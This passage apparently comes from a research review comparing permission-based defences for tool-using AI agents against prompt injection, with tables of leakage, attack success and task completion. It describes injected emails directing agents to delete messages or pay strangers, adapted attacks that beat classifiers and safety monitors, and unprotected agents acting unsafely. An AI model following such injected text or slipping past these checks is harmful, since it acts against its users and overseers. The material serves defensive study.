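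Shi and colleagues compared different ways of answering those requests. The 1.0% attack success rate comes from a setting that approved everything, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every added permission, the rate fell to 0%. That is a best case, because they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients. Most of Progent's protection against these attacks did not depend on the user. MiniScope depends on the user much more. If an email tells the assistant to delete messages and this needs a new scope, MiniScope asks the user, and the attack proceeds if the user carelessly approves.

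Fatigue can also lead users to grant broad permissions that outlast the task. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a user tired of prompts chooses "always allow" for a file-search tool while working in a sales folder. The same permission later lets the agent search the user's home directory, because the harness recorded only the tool's name and not the folder. The example is an illustration and doesn't show how often people make such choices.

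Some harnesses replace the user's approval with a model's. Claude Code's Auto mode has a classifier that blocks calls it classifies as destructive, irreversible or outside the user's declared environment. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, it reduced task completion only from 92.4% to 89.0% and blocked at most 8 of 316 legitimate calls. But it would have allowed 74 of 581 attacks (13%), a larger share than any of the other four defences they tested.

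*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging permission systems by how many calls they wrongly deny and how much they burden users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) adds that a call can comply with every permission even when the evidence for it is out of date or there are too few people to review it.

### Privilege that defences leave open

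An attack success rate covers only what an agent tried to do. If the model ignores an injection, the test never reveals whether the defence would have blocked the harmful call. Ajar therefore puts the calls to the defence directly. It takes AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, generates calls that each task does not need, and records which ones the defence would allow. Its main measure, here called leakage, is

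leakage = Σ *w*(*c*) over unneeded calls allowed / Σ *w*(*c*) over all unneeded calls,

where *w*(*c*) is the weight of call *c*. A reversible action that affects only the user's own data has a weight of 1, and an irreversible one that affects money or other people has a weight of 27. Suppose a task has one unneeded call of each kind. A defence that blocks only the first has a leakage of 27/28, or 96%, while one that blocks only the second has a leakage of 4%.

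The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the rules or judging the calls. An attack counts as open if the defence would allow every call the attack needs. AC4A is an access-control system in which a model writes the rules once per task. Permission Assistant uses a model to predict which calls the user would permit.

| Defence | Leakage | Attacks left open | Tasks completed without defence | With defence |
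|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, but AC4A reduced task completion by 35 percentage points, while Progent did not reduce it. Tight permissions therefore do not have to cause a large loss of utility. Rules written from the answer key had a leakage of only 0.2% while allowing 91% of the calls that a typical task needs, so all five defences have room to improve.

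The first four defences have overlapping confidence intervals, so their order by leakage is uncertain. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of Ajar's labels, and the rest depend on how Sharma and colleagues constructed the calls. For an open attack to succeed, the agent would still have to read the planted text and obey it.

Ajar tests one part of the defence Progent, its ability to update its rules during a task. When Sharma and colleagues turned the updates off, Progent's leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of necessary calls it allowed barely changed, from 90.2% to 88.8%. Updating the rules thus removed privileges that the tasks did not need, apparently without hindering the work.

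### The same defences in three harnesses

In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defence that works in one harness can fail in another. They ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on 200 tasks, trying five security modes in each of three harnesses. One harness works step by step, another has a second agent that criticises each proposed action, and the third adds a memory of reusable skills. One security mode had no protection. The others used a safety prompt, a filter on inputs and outputs, a filter combined with a model that audits the agent's reasoning, and the full SafeHarness system, which filters incoming text, checks proposed calls, limits tool privileges, and restores an earlier state after an attack.

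The table shows results under attack with the model's reasoning mode off. A safe completion is a task the agent finished without unsafe behaviour, which may include correctly refusing it.

| Harness | Attack success: no protection | Safety prompt | SafeHarness | Safe completions: no protection | Safety prompt | SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 49.2% | 38.7% | 26.4% | 45.6% | 55.7% | 67.5% |
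| With a critic | 39.4% | 29.2% | 20.2% | 48.1% | 62.3% | 59.4% |
| With skill memory | 60.9% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 33.9% | 41.9% | 56.5% |

SafeHarness lowered the attack success rate by 19 to 23 points in every harness, so its effect depended little on the harness. The choice of harness mattered about as much as adding SafeHarness, since the rates for the best and worst unprotected harnesses differed by 21.5 points. The two filtering modes lowered the rate by only 4 to 6 points. With reasoning on, SafeHarness lowered it by 24 to 25 points in two harnesses but by only 16.5 in the one with a critic, although the paper's text gives a reduction of at least 23.9 points for all three.

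In the harness with a critic, the safety prompt alone produced more safe completions than SafeHarness, with and without reasoning. Lin and colleagues attribute SafeHarness's lower completion rate in this harness to blocked unsafe actions, but this comparison suggests that it also blocked some useful work.

These rates are probably weaker evidence about attackers than they seem. The published totals are consistent with a scoring rule that counts any unsafe behaviour during an attacked task as a successful attack. If that is the rule, the unprotected step-by-step agent behaved unsafely in 46.5% of tasks without an attack and in 49.2% with one. Most of SafeHarness's benefit would then come from preventing mistakes and compliance with harmful requests, not from stopping attackers. The tools were also simulated. The comparison adds all the protections at once, so it cannot show how much the privilege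 limits contributed.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

The main objection to this evidence is that defences look stronger than they are when they are tested only on fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed this in 2025 for many published defences.

The usual argument for enforcing a limit outside the model is that it does not rely on the model's judgement. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It tested ten defences with attacks adapted to each, by an attacker who could see only whether an attempt had succeeded. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injected text, stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but adapted attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks on that agent close to zero, and adapted attacks weakened all of them except Progent, which enforces limits outside the model.

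A stricter test assumes that the attacker has already manipulated the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by adding the attacker's tool call to the agent's output after its first legitimate call. The test therefore measures how well external limits prevent harm, without crediting them when the model itself resists. Some attacks still fail with no defence, for example because the agent has not yet loaded the data to be stolen.

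One weakness in the reply is that a model often writes the limits. Software enforces Progent's rules exactly, but a language model proposes them, partly from text that an attacker may have written. Shi and colleagues attacked this step in three ways while approving every added permission, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. Models also write inconsistent rules when there is no attacker. When Sharma and colleagues ran AC4A three times on identical input, its leakage varied from 9.6% to 13.6%.

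Rules are also hard to write when the user tells the agent to follow someone else's text. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the content said. If a user asks an assistant to do everything on a colleague's to-do list, the request doesn't specify which tools the assistant needs. The harness must either grant permissions after the assistant has read the list or ask the user about each one.
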